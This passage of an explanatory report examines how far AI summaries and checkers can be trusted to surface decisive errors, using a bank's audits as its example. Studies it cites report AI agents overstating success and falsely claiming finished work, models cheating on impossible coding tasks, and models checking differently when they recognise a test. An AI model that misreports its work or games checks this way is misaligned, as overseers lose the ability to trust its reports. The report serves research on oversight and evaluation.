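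Detection rates depend heavily on the kind of error. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85.2 percent of the experimental errors and 83.3 percent of the false claims, but only 47.3 percent of the small changes to formulas and numbers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* shows a similar spread for GPT-5.5 in free-form reviews, from 22 percent for one type of planted error to 80 percent for another. The false figure in passage 640 looks most like a small numerical change, so the bank should be wary of an average over all types. However, some of those small changes may not have been real errors. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, they judged that two were not errors and five were ambiguous, and these were concentrated among numerical changes and empirical claims.

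Passage 640 also cites the document that contradicts it, and models can be poor at noticing this. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tests whether models notice that a legal citation doesn't support the statement attached to it. The models caught nearly all of the easy examples, but far fewer when the citation named the right case and pointed to the wrong place in it. On the hardest examples from court opinions, they caught between 36.5 and 60.6 percent. They often accepted a source because it was on the same topic as the statement. A summarizer that does this might open the bank's loan contract, see that it concerns the right company and debt, and move on without comparing the amounts.

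More reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. High reasoning effort raised the share of the hardest examples that GPT-5.4 caught from 48.5 to 59.8 percent for court opinions and from 64.0 to 82.0 percent for legal briefs.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* suggests how a model can read an error and miss it. The researchers gave a model just one of the faulty proofs and asked it to sign the proof off. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step with the condition the standard argument needs instead of the weaker one on the page, which left nothing to object to. It also stated that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest that the model may have been reconstructing a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given, but they offer this only as an interpretation. If they are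 right, errors will be hardest to catch where the surrounding work looks most conventional.

### Flaws that reviewers found in real papers

The best evidence in favour of AI summarizers comes from a study of flaws already present in papers, rather than planted errors like those discussed so far. In *PRISM*, Loc, Viet and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews by five AI systems. For each paper, they collected every flaw that any human or AI reviewer raised, used an AI model to check each one against the paper, and kept the valid ones. A system called Reviewer2 raised 64.4 percent of the critical flaws on this list, such as errors of method or faulty proofs. Human reviews raised 31.1 percent on average, close to the share of planted errors that reviewers for the *BMJ* found.

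Reviewer2 still led when Loc and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other AI models as judges. The main judge rejected only about 3.6 percent of the flaws that Reviewer2 raised, so the lead didn't come from raising many false alarms, although the researchers note that this judge tended not to reject flaws. A specialized system may not be necessary, since on a subset of 60 papers the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised 68.5 percent of the critical flaws in response to a single prompt.

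For a bank choosing between a human reader and an AI summarizer, this counts in favour of the AI. But three of the five AI systems did worse than the human reviews, with rates between 19.7 and 24.5 percent, so the choice of system matters a great deal. The rates also probably overstate the share of flaws caught, because the list omits any flaw that every reviewer missed. And a critical flaw in this study isn't necessarily a decisive error. Human experts and the AI judge agreed only weakly on which flaws were critical, and many of the papers were accepted despite having critical flaws.

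In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, against 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. But a single AI reviewer raised only 27.1 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8 percent. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper, which may explain some of the points they missed. A reviewer can make excellent criticisms and still leave out most of what another expert would have noticed, and the bank needs to know about those omissions.

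*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports tests of AI models on biomedical papers in which a human evaluator had noted 13 contradictions. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found any of these, and they found just one, although they also found contradictions that the evaluator had missed. Both are now older models, and the contradictions had little effect on the papers' reliability, so the models may have omitted some as too minor.

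### Errors that drop out of the report

The reporting stage is hard to measure by itself, because the final report looks the same whether the model missed an error or noticed it and left it out. But some results show how much reporting depends on the number of problems a summary has room for.

In *FLAWS*, the models listed suspicious excerpts in order of importance. GPT 5 had the right excerpt in its list of ten for 39.1 percent of papers, in its top three for 19.2 percent, and in first place for 9.0 percent. A reviewer who asked for a summary of only the most serious problem would therefore have missed more than three quarters of the errors GPT 5 found, though each extra entry takes time to check.

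Review systems that select their comments show a similar loss. Nguyen and colleagues tested 'coarse, which has several AI agents comment on a paper and then filters the comments. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught 20.7 percent of the planted errors, while the same model caught 31.0 percent with one plain prompt. Reviewer3, a commercial product, caught 26.5 percent. Nguyen and colleagues think both systems probably scored low because they give the author only five to ten high-priority comments per paper.

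Developers have good reasons to filter comments. When Nguyen and colleagues sorted the comments that users of a public version of OpenAIReview had voted down, false alarms were the largest group, at 38.5 percent. For an author who wants useful feedback, a short list of sound criticisms may well be better than a long one with mistakes. But the bank needs to see the comment about passage 640. If a filter removes it along with 20 trivial comments, the summary is more pleasant to read but useless for the bank's decision.

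### Agents reporting on their own work

Yang and colleagues sampled agents' reports on their own work and found that 37 percent, or 162 reports, contained at least one claim that was unfaithful to the agent's records. Of those, 100 contained more than one. The agents made these errors even though they already had a record of what they did, which should have made reading the easy stage.

To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 false or unsupported claims, which agents had conceded after a user challenged them. They sorted the claims into four groups, with some claims belonging to more than one:

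- Overstated success made up 69.3 percent, such as announcing that a task was complete when part of it was missing.
- Misreported observations made up 13.3 percent. One agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten.
- Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4 percent, typically a guess about the cause of a fault that the agent presented as established.
- Misattributed evidence made up 8.3 percent, such as crediting a test result to the wrong version of a program.

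A wrong count of pending tasks is a nuisance, but other false claims could easily change a decision. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had examined the previous version and the new one hadn't started. Another passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had merged the change into the wrong branch, so the change never reached the place where the user needed it. Such reports are convincing because the agents did run the tests and the health check.

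A checker that can see the agent's records catches these problems much more easily. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the tests of scientific papers. It compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions, using the four groups as a guide to what to look for. On 2,356 claims from the sampled reports, it flagged 87.0 percent of the unfaithful ones, and 90.9 percent of its warnings were correct. When the same model was given the same records but asked only a general question about unfaithful claims, it flagged 59.7 percent, and 78.8 percent of its warnings were correct.

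FaithDetector is some of the most encouraging evidence so far, because agents made these errors in real work. Better guidance raised the catch rate without adding false alarms. But the researchers say their own annotations may share errors with the detector, which would inflate its score. The reports also all come from developers who agreed to share logs from public code projects, so the rates may differ inside a company.

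FaithDetector also addresses a narrower question than the bank's, because it checks whether a report matches the record, and an accurate report can describe faulty work. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new AI agents from a written description of what a user wanted. The builders could test the new agents on a couple of example cases, and the researchers then tested them on cases the builders hadn't seen. Agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. A builder could truthfully report the score of 90, giving FaithDetector nothing to flag, but the user would be wrong to conclude that the new agent works. Wang and colleagues also found false reports, in which builders claimed to have completed work that their own records showed they hadn't.

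### How far do results on planted errors carry over?

Researchers plant errors so that they know what a checker should find. Nobody knows how many natural errors there are, as the list of flaws in *PRISM* illustrates. Missing a planted error is therefore solid evidence that a checker can overlook an error of that kind, but catching one is weaker evidence that it can find natural errors, which may be harder to spot.

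*RTLReviewBench* (2026) compares how well AI models catch natural and planted bugs in code that describes computer hardware. Twelve models reviewed versions of the same 42 designs, some with a bug that an AI model had made while writing the code and some with a bug that researchers had planted by changing a single operation. The models missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. Both catch rates are high, at 94.4 and 98.2 percent, although the models also rejected 22 percent of the correct designs. But a company that used the planted-bug test to estimate how many bugs would go undetected would expect only about a third of the actual number. *RTLReviewBench* suggests that planted bugs are easier to notice because each changes one visible element, whereas an AI model's own bugs are part of code that the model wrote to look right.

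The gap was wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026). The system answers questions by querying a database and holds back any answer with a low confidence score. When the researchers planted errors in correct answers, the system's AI-based checks stopped 70 to 90 percent of them, and its fixed rules stopped all the errors of the kinds they covered. But the system held back only 43.7 percent of the wrong answers that the AI model had produced by itself. One likely reason is that the planted errors came from the same checklist the system uses to look for errors. A bank could overestimate its summarizer in the same way if it tested only for mistakes it already knows to worry about.

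An AI model that plants the errors can introduce its own bias. Nguyen and colleagues used AI models to write and filter their planted errors, and they acknowledge that the results may lean towards mistakes that AI reviewers notice easily. If so, their 71.6 percent overstates the catch rate for the errors that matter most to human experts. More generally, *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for detecting false statements by AI models, points out that artificial errors reflect the procedure that created them, so good performance on them doesn't necessarily transfer to the errors that models make naturally.

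Planted errors aren't always easier to find, though. *DataTrace* (2026) tests whether AI agents can trace a fault in a data system to its cause. GPT-5 named the right cause at the first attempt for 43 percent of planted faults and 70 percent of real ones, while GPT-5-mini did so for 19 percent and 45 percent. There were only ten real incidents, nearly all of one kind, so these differences may come more from the mix of faults than from planting. Still, they rule out a simple correction, such as always taking a third off the catch rate from a test with planted errors.

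The three models in *DataTrace* ranked in the same order on planted faults as on real ones. Three models are too few to prove much, but it makes sense that a comparison between summarizers would carry over to real faults better than their catch rates would. Suppose a bank plants 50 errors in old audits, and one summarizer catches 45 of them while another catches 20. The bank has good reason to prefer the first, but it shouldn't conclude that the first will catch 90 percent of the errors in next year's audits.

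## Can a reviewer tell from a summary whether an error was left out?

The bank can plant errors in old audits to learn which of two summarizers misses fewer of them. But a loan officer reading the summary of today's audit needs to know whether this summary has left out a decisive error. Ideally, the officer could judge that from the summary itself.

A false statement in a summary at least gives the reader something to check. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) draws on 147 pieces of feedback from ten physicians about AI summaries of patient records. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe when it was moderate. A physician who doubts that description can settle the matter by checking the record. But the physicians reported missing information more often than invented information. Lin, Welch and colleagues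 (2026), in *OmitEHR*, put the figures for that study at 46 omissions and five inventions.

Checking for omissions also takes much more work than checking what the summary says. If the summary of the bank's audit contains 20 statements, the officer can check them all with 20 lookups, however long the audit is. To confirm that the summary leaves out nothing important, the officer would have to go through all 1,000 passages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Spot checks don't help much, because a few random passages will almost never include the problem that the summary omits.

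### Asking an AI judge what is missing

The bank could ask an AI judge to compare the summary with the whole report. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested how well such judges notice omissions in clinical notes. The researchers made 500 pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. In 298 pairs, one note omitted a fact, and in the other 202, one note added or altered a fact. AI judges scored the notes against a transcript of the consultation.

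The researchers tried eight versions of the judge. Counting ties as half, these scored the faulty note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent of pairs with a removed fact. Guessing would give 50 percent. The judges had to answer without reasoning first, which may have lowered their accuracy. But a judge from a second model family did reason first and showed the same gap, with 95 to 96 percent for added or altered facts and 55 to 68 percent for removed ones.

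People may not share this weakness. In the study of AI-drafted replies to patients that PCMed Project summarizes, physicians caught omissions about as often as false statements. But they missed most of both, and the study was small, so the comparison is rough.

The AI judges improved when they checked notes for specific facts instead of answering an open question about omissions. A model can search a note for a particular allergy, but it has nothing specific to search for when asked whether anything is missing. One system listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each of them in the note. It flagged 24.6 percent of notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of complete notes. When a single prompt told the judge to follow the same procedure, those rates were 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent. Both versions still miss most omissions, but their warnings are useful evidence that something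 was left out, which was barely true of the earlier judges.

This approach only works if a person or system can identify which facts to look for. Two papers from November 2026 handle that requirement differently.

### Changing a fact to see whether the summary depends on it

Karkehabadi and colleagues assume that someone has already chosen the fact to check. Their method, COVERAGE-TRACE, changes that fact in the source, keeps the summary unchanged, and measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given each version of the source. Suppose the method changes the debts in passage 640 from $4 million to $6 million. The probability should fall sharply for a digest that repeats the $4 million figure, but stay about the same for one that says only that the company's finances are sound, which suggests that the second digest omits the figure.

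To state this precisely, let the summary *S* consist of *T* tokens (words or parts of words), s₁ to s_T. Given a source *X*, its average log-likelihood per token is:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

If X′ is the source with the changed fact, the method computes:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large Δ suggests that the summary covers the fact, and a small one suggests that it doesn't. The full version averages Δ over up to three replacements, so the result depends less on any one of them.

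Karkehabadi and colleagues tested COVERAGE-TRACE on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were nearly the same, but one left out or blurred a single fact, for example by writing "a large share" instead of "nearly three quarters". The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a random summary with an omission as more suspect than a random summary without one. Guessing gives 0.5. COVERAGE-TRACE scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four different language models, while the best text-only comparison method scored 0.640. When the researchers shuffled the changes, so that each summary was matched with a change meant for another, the scores fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, which shows that the method responds to the chosen fact.

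The method also responds to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the ranking of the two summaries. When the researchers subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording, the scores dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. They also cut each source to 3,500 characters, roughly a page or two, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on a long output.

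Even a perfect version of COVERAGE-TRACE wouldn't find the bank's error. Karkehabadi and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of which facts to check outside the method's scope. If the officer asks about the figure in passage 640, the method should correctly report that the digest covers it. To get a warning, the officer would have to ask whether the digest mentions that the contract puts the debts at $40 million, and would only know to ask that after finding the error. The method could still be useful for facts that every summary should include, such as the total debt or the auditor's reservations.

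### Learning from what clinicians used to include

Lin and colleagues try to learn which facts matter from the summaries of hospital stays that clinicians have written for decades, since each is evidence of what its author considered worth including. They had an AI model label whether the clinician's summary reflected each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, then trained a smaller model to predict these labels. For a new patient, their system, OmitEHR, ranks the sentences in the record, has a language model check whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100, and shows the clinician those it doesn't cover. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary on average.

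Two clinicians reviewed OmitEHR's ten highest-ranked warnings for each of 25 AI-written summaries, without knowing whether each warning came from OmitEHR or a rival system. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of the 250 warnings as clinically meaningful omissions, or 5.64 per summary. The rival system, which asked a language model to judge the importance of every sentence, averaged 3.32. The clinicians often disagreed, and both confirmed only 71 of OmitEHR's warnings. But 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both confirmed, so OmitEHR is a practical way to find gaps that a reader of the summary alone would probably not notice.

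However, the study measured how many of OmitEHR's warnings were right, not how many omissions it missed. Counting those would have required clinicians to read entire records, at about 580 sentences per admission. On average, the top 100 sentences included only about 52 percent of the sentences that AI had labeled as belonging in a summary, partly because many records have more than 100 such sentences. A summary could easily have a serious gap even if OmitEHR finds nothing. The researchers also didn't show the clinicians any warnings they knew to be wrong, so it's unclear how readily the clinicians would have confirmed a bad one.

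OmitEHR relies on past summaries having included what mattered and on new cases resembling old ones. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may miss important information. A similar system trained on the bank's old audit summaries would learn that they always give the debts due within the year. It would look for that figure in the new summary, find $4 million, and raise no warning. If it could also read the loan contract, it might flag that the summary omits the clause with the $40 million, but only if clauses of that kind had appeared often enough in past summaries. Unusual problems are the hardest to learn from past summaries, and decisive errors may well be unusual.

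### Better displays and more confident readers

People might notice more if AI agents presented their work better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web for them. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

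In the first study, participants could read the agent's log of its steps, which included short summaries. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the participants noticed.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized a wrong answer 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 percent of the time with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, so format alone may not explain the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

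For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with the new interface and half with the ordinary log. The researchers report the results as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation and corrects for small samples.

| Measure | Ordinary log | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
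|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge, when an error was found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate, and they felt more confident when they were wrong. They made 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. Working back from the published averages, participants seem to have missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface and gained the two extra correct judgements by rejecting fewer right answers. The sample is too small to establish any of these effects firmly. The interval for the difference in speed includes zero, and the interval for the difference in confidence only just excludes it.

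The interface's one feature aimed at omissions marked a requirement as unknown when the agent hadn't found the information. Participants in the second study praised the checklist for showing what the agent couldn't find. But the researchers prepared the marks from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. A display like this can only reveal gaps that the agent reports, and agents often report complete reviews that they didn't carry out. One participant admitted trusting that the agent had searched thoroughly, with no real way to check.

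A larger study suggests that people can be confident and wrong even with the work itself in front of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

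Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed more defects in the second round, but their confidence predicted success no better than before.

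Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 failures, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as rerunning an example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its work. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge with an equal refund would expose this mistake at once, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't see what it meant.

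Dissanayake and colleagues also found a hint that people relax quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference could be due to chance. If it holds up, it would be a problem for a bank whose summaries are mostly clean and right.

The tasks were short and artificial, and the share of defects fixed ranged from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another, so 28 out of 71 isn't a general rate. Participants' confidence was poor evidence that they had caught the problem, and this probably holds outside the study. Time spent was better evidence, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Someone who reads only a summary has less to examine than these participants did.

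### When a summary beats the evidence behind it

The most favourable evidence comes from the experiment with invented languages, in which a weaker AI model judged translations using a stronger model's summary of the grammar. With the best summaries, the weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, was right up to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A summary of 150 to 300 tokens helped it more than all 100 translated examples did. An even weaker model couldn't translate using a summary, but it judged translations with 64 percent accuracy when it had one, compared with 51 percent when it had only a glossary.

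When Gemma had to produce translations itself, it got 43 percent right with the best summary and 40 percent with the 100 examples, which is no real difference. With both, it got 50 percent right. A reader with limited time or ability can therefore get more from a good summary than from the raw material, and still more from both.

But Gemma used the summary as a set of rules for judging new translations. It didn't have to judge the summary itself, and the summaries varied widely in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93 percent of the test phrases correctly by itself, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 99 percent. Yet Sonnet's best summary helped Gemma only as much as about 15 examples did, while Opus's best helped as much as all 100. Being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at summarizing it, so the bank shouldn't assume that its best audit system will also write the most useful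 summaries.

For one of the languages, Opus and Sonnet both wrote their summaries as tidy numbered lists of rules. Sonnet's list put the verb in the middle of the sentence, when it belongs at the end. A reader couldn't detect this mistake from the list alone, but could with the glossary and a single example. Claude Haiku 4.5's summary named one word that makes a sentence negative but omitted a more common one. To discover that omission, a reader would need an example that happened to contain the missing word.

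The researchers also scrambled the word order in half of the examples. Sonnet still stated a definite order, which was wrong. Opus more often declined to commit to one, which the researchers reasonably treat as better behaviour. In the example they give, however, Opus wrote that subject, object and verb could come "in any order", so a reader would conclude that the language has free word order. Even this more cautious summary didn't mention that half of the evidence was faulty, which is what an overseer would most want to know.

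The researchers conclude that summaries may help people oversee large amounts of AI research, as long as the summarizer isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly working against the people who oversee it. They also warn that a summary may leave out rare but important findings. Decisive errors are often both rare and important, so a summary may leave them out too.

### What the loan officer can judge from the page

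An officer who knows the business can learn a fair amount from the summary alone. A summary that contradicts itself or never mentions debts is plainly inadequate. It also helps when the summarizer admits that it couldn't open the loan contract, or makes statements specific enough to look up. In all these cases, the officer can notice a missing item because the officer expected it or the summary points to it.

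An officer can't spot an omission from the summary alone if they have no reason to expect the missing item. A summary that lists no problem with passage 640 could read the same whether or not the summarizer had opened the loan contract, so the officer couldn't find out by rereading it.

The bank could instead require the summarizer to record every comparison it made, in lines such as "passage 640: $4 million, agrees with the loan contract". If the summarizer hadn't made a comparison properly, the record would contain a false statement rather than an omission, and the officer could discover it by opening the contract. But a line for each of 1,000 passages would be another long output, and an officer who opens the contract is no longer judging by the summary alone.

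## Is the summarizer easier to oversee than the work it summarizes?

An officer who can't tell whether today's summary has left something out can still ask how often the summarizer leaves things out. That replaces a question about 1,000 passages with a question about one AI system. Whether this makes the bank's problem smaller depends on how much work it takes to measure the catch rate, and on whether the measured rate still holds when the summarizer gets real work.

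### Checking the checker

To measure the catch rate, the bank needs some audits whose decisive errors it already knows. If loan officers find those errors by reading audits in full, they are doing the work the summary was supposed to replace. A second AI system could look for them instead, but then the bank would need to measure that system's catch rate in the same way.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, describes this regress for AI systems that review code. Researchers usually score these reviewers against software tests, but tests miss bugs. Writing better tests is the job the AI reviewer was meant to take over, and a stronger AI judge would also need checking.

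A small experiment in the paper shows how an unreliable answer key distorts the results. Kadaboina planted bugs in the reference solutions to 100 short programming problems from two standard collections, and had three Claude models vote on whether each solution was faulty. The models caught nearly all the planted bugs in both collections, but they also flagged 5 percent of the unaltered solutions in one collection and 41.7 percent in the other. Some of these apparent false alarms were correct, because the reference solutions had real defects that the tests didn't cover. Only one person judged the disputed cases, and the wording of the instructions may have suited one collection better, so it's unclear how much of the gap the defects explain. Still, a bank that scores its summarizer on audits it assumes are sound could likewise count correct findings as errors.

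A good track record doesn't show that a summarizer can be trusted. If one audit in 100 has a decisive error, a summarizer that calls every audit sound is right 99 percent of the time but misses every decisive error. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) makes this point with a rule called OpenTrust, under which a judge believes whatever an AI says. Because current models usually tell the truth, the judge ends up with accurate beliefs even though nobody oversees the AI.

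They propose a different measure, which compares the probability that the judge believes an AI arguing for the true answer (p₁) with the probability that the judge believes one arguing for a false answer (p₀). The score is log p₁ − log p₀. A judge who believes the truthful AI with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6 scores about 0.29, while a judge who blindly trusts both scores zero. The bank could similarly compare how often its summarizer clears sound audits with how often it clears faulty ones, but it would still need some audits that it knows to be faulty.

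Questioning the summarizer may not be a reliable way for the loan officer to check it. In a demonstration with 100 school-level maths questions, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let a weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, question an adviser that argued for an assigned answer. This arrangement favoured true answers less than having the judge ignore the adviser, and the researchers suggest that the exchange made the judge easier to manipulate. A loan officer may be harder to fool than GPT-4o-mini, but the result is a reason not to treat a convincing conversation with the summarizer as a check on it.

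### One test for thousands of summaries

The bank can best answer the regress by planting the errors itself in old audits that it has good reason to think are sound, so that it knows where they are without searching. The test result is also evidence about every similar audit the summarizer handles afterwards, whereas reading one audit in full verifies only that audit.

To see how many planted errors the bank needs, suppose the summarizer misses a fraction μ of them, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it catches all *n* is then:

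(1 − μ)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution is close to μ = 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A summarizer that catches all of 300 planted errors therefore has a miss rate below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To support the same claim, the bank needs a test with 473 planted errors if the summarizer misses one, and 628 if it misses two.

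Most of the summarizers tested so far don't come close to a perfect score. A test of about the same size is still useful for them, because 320 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate near 70 percent to within about five percentage points.

Natural errors would take far longer to collect. If one audit in 100 has a decisive error, the bank would have to review about 30,000 audits in full to find 300. At ten hours each, that is 300,000 hours, or about 150 working years. The actual total would be higher, because a full read catches only 80 percent of decisive errors in the bank's example. The test would also include only errors that officers had found, so it would provide little evidence about the errors people miss.

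If planting an error instead takes an hour and reading the resulting summary takes half an hour, the test takes 450 hours. Spread over 10,000 audits a year, that is less than three minutes per audit.

Testing the summarizer can also take much less work than testing the system that writes the audits. Suppose the bank wants fewer than one audit in 1,000 to get through with an undetected error. If it relied on the audit system alone, it would have to read 3,000 audits in full and find no errors, even if its officers never missed one. With a summarizer, it could read 300 audits in full and, if it found no errors, conclude that fewer than 1 percent of audits are faulty. It could also plant 29 errors and, if the summarizer caught them all, conclude that the summarizer misses fewer than 10 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives fewer than one audit in 1,000 with an undetected error. The bank can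 be 95 percent confident in each rate, so it can be at least 90 percent confident in both.

Testing the summarizer takes less work because every planted error tests it, while a reliable author makes so few errors that most of its work reveals little about how often it fails. But the multiplication is valid only if the summarizer catches the author's real errors as often as the planted ones.

### When a good test result doesn't carry over

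The rule of three allows for bad luck in the choice of planted errors, but not for planted errors that differ in kind from real ones. Suppose the summarizer catches 99 percent of errors like the planted ones, but a fifth of real decisive errors are of other kinds, and it catches only half of those. It then misses almost 11 percent of real decisive errors. Planting 3,000 errors of the same kinds instead of 300 would only make the bank more confident in the wrong figure. Such a mismatch probably explains why the database system described earlier stopped far more planted errors than natural ones.

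A second risk is that the summarizer may be less reliable on audits that are harder than the ones used to test it. The bank can plant errors only in audits it understands well enough to know what would be wrong, so its test will tend to consist of familiar cases. AI systems often behave worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished 29 percent of the time. Those models were doing the work rather than summarizing it, but a summarizer that can't follow a complicated set of accounts may likewise report a check it didn't complete.

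The summarizer may also share the author's blind spots, especially if the same model does both jobs. The same problem can develop between different models whenever the author uses the summarizer to improve its drafts.

Suppose the audit system makes two kinds of error equally often. The summarizer catches 90 percent of one kind, such as arithmetic slips, and 10 percent of the other, such as misread contracts, so its overall catch rate is 50 percent. The bank then lets the audit system check each draft with the summarizer and fix whatever it flags. Of every 100 errors, 50 remain, and 45 of those are misread contracts. When the summarizer reviews the finished audits, it catches only nine of the 50, or 18 percent.

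The audits are now twice as good, so the bank was right to let the author use the summarizer. But the 50 percent catch rate measured in the test no longer applies when the officer asks for a summary. The bank would do better to use one summarizer for drafting and another for the final review, as long as the two don't miss the same errors.

Finally, a summarizer may behave differently when it recognizes a test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims, raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work, and disagreed mainly about how sensitive that assessment was. Such an assessment can miss problems if the model knows it is being tested.

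Lijo's AI reviewer checked far less when it expected few errors. Similarly, a summarizer that receives 300 audits, each with an obvious planted mistake, may infer that errors are common and check more carefully than it would in ordinary use, even if it has no bad intentions.

The bank could avoid this by planting errors in live work at about the natural rate and removing them before anyone acts on the audit. At one error per 100 audits and 10,000 audits a year, planting 300 would take three years. By then, the developer would probably have replaced the model, and the new version would need a new test. So the bank has to choose between a quick test that the summarizer might detect and a slow one that may be out of date when it ends.

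### Making a few true labels go further

If planted errors aren't representative enough, the bank has to go back to natural errors and rely on people who can establish which audits are faulty. Statisticians call each verified answer a *true label*. Several methods try to reduce how many true labels are needed by combining them with many cheap AI verdicts.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of true labels to measure how often an AI judge recognizes real failures and how often it raises false alarms. It then adjusts the pass mark. If α is the highest acceptable share of faulty outputs, *s* is the judge's catch rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate, the highest acceptable share of warnings is:

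α′ = f + (s − f)α

Suppose the bank will tolerate faults in 10 percent of audits, and believes that its summarizer has a catch rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The audits then pass if fewer than 16 percent of them get a warning. If 14 percent do, the bank will estimate that about 7 percent are faulty. But if the catch rate is really 30 percent, the limit should have been 12 percent, and a 14 percent warning rate means that 20 percent of the audits are faulty. The bank's conclusion therefore depends on an accurate estimate of *s*, which comes from the true labels.

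Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, its verdicts can replace at most half of the true labels needed to estimate that model's performance. This limit applies to any method that corrects the judge's bias.

Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and the judge misjudges 10 of the 100. The most useful judge with that error rate flags all 10 wrong answers, along with 10 right ones. With an unlimited supply of AI verdicts, the share of true labels saved is the square of the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, which is 44 percent here. That share approaches one half as errors get rarer, but never exceeds it. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in practice.

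So if the bank needs 1,000 full reads to estimate how often its audit system fails, and its summarizer is no more reliable than that system, it will still need at least 500 full reads with the summarizer's help. At ten hours each, that is at least 5,000 hours of reading. A stronger judge could save more, but for the newest and most capable models there may not be one. The result also concerns an average over many outputs, so it doesn't help an officer decide whether to trust a particular audit.

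Some methods estimate a checker's catch rate without true labels by comparing several imperfect checkers. Suppose two checkers review the same audits, and the first finds 70 percent of the errors that the second finds. If their misses are independent, the first checker's catch rate is about 70 percent. But if both are blind to the same 40 percent of all errors, and each independently finds 70 percent of the rest, the comparison still gives 70 percent, while the real catch rate is 42 percent.

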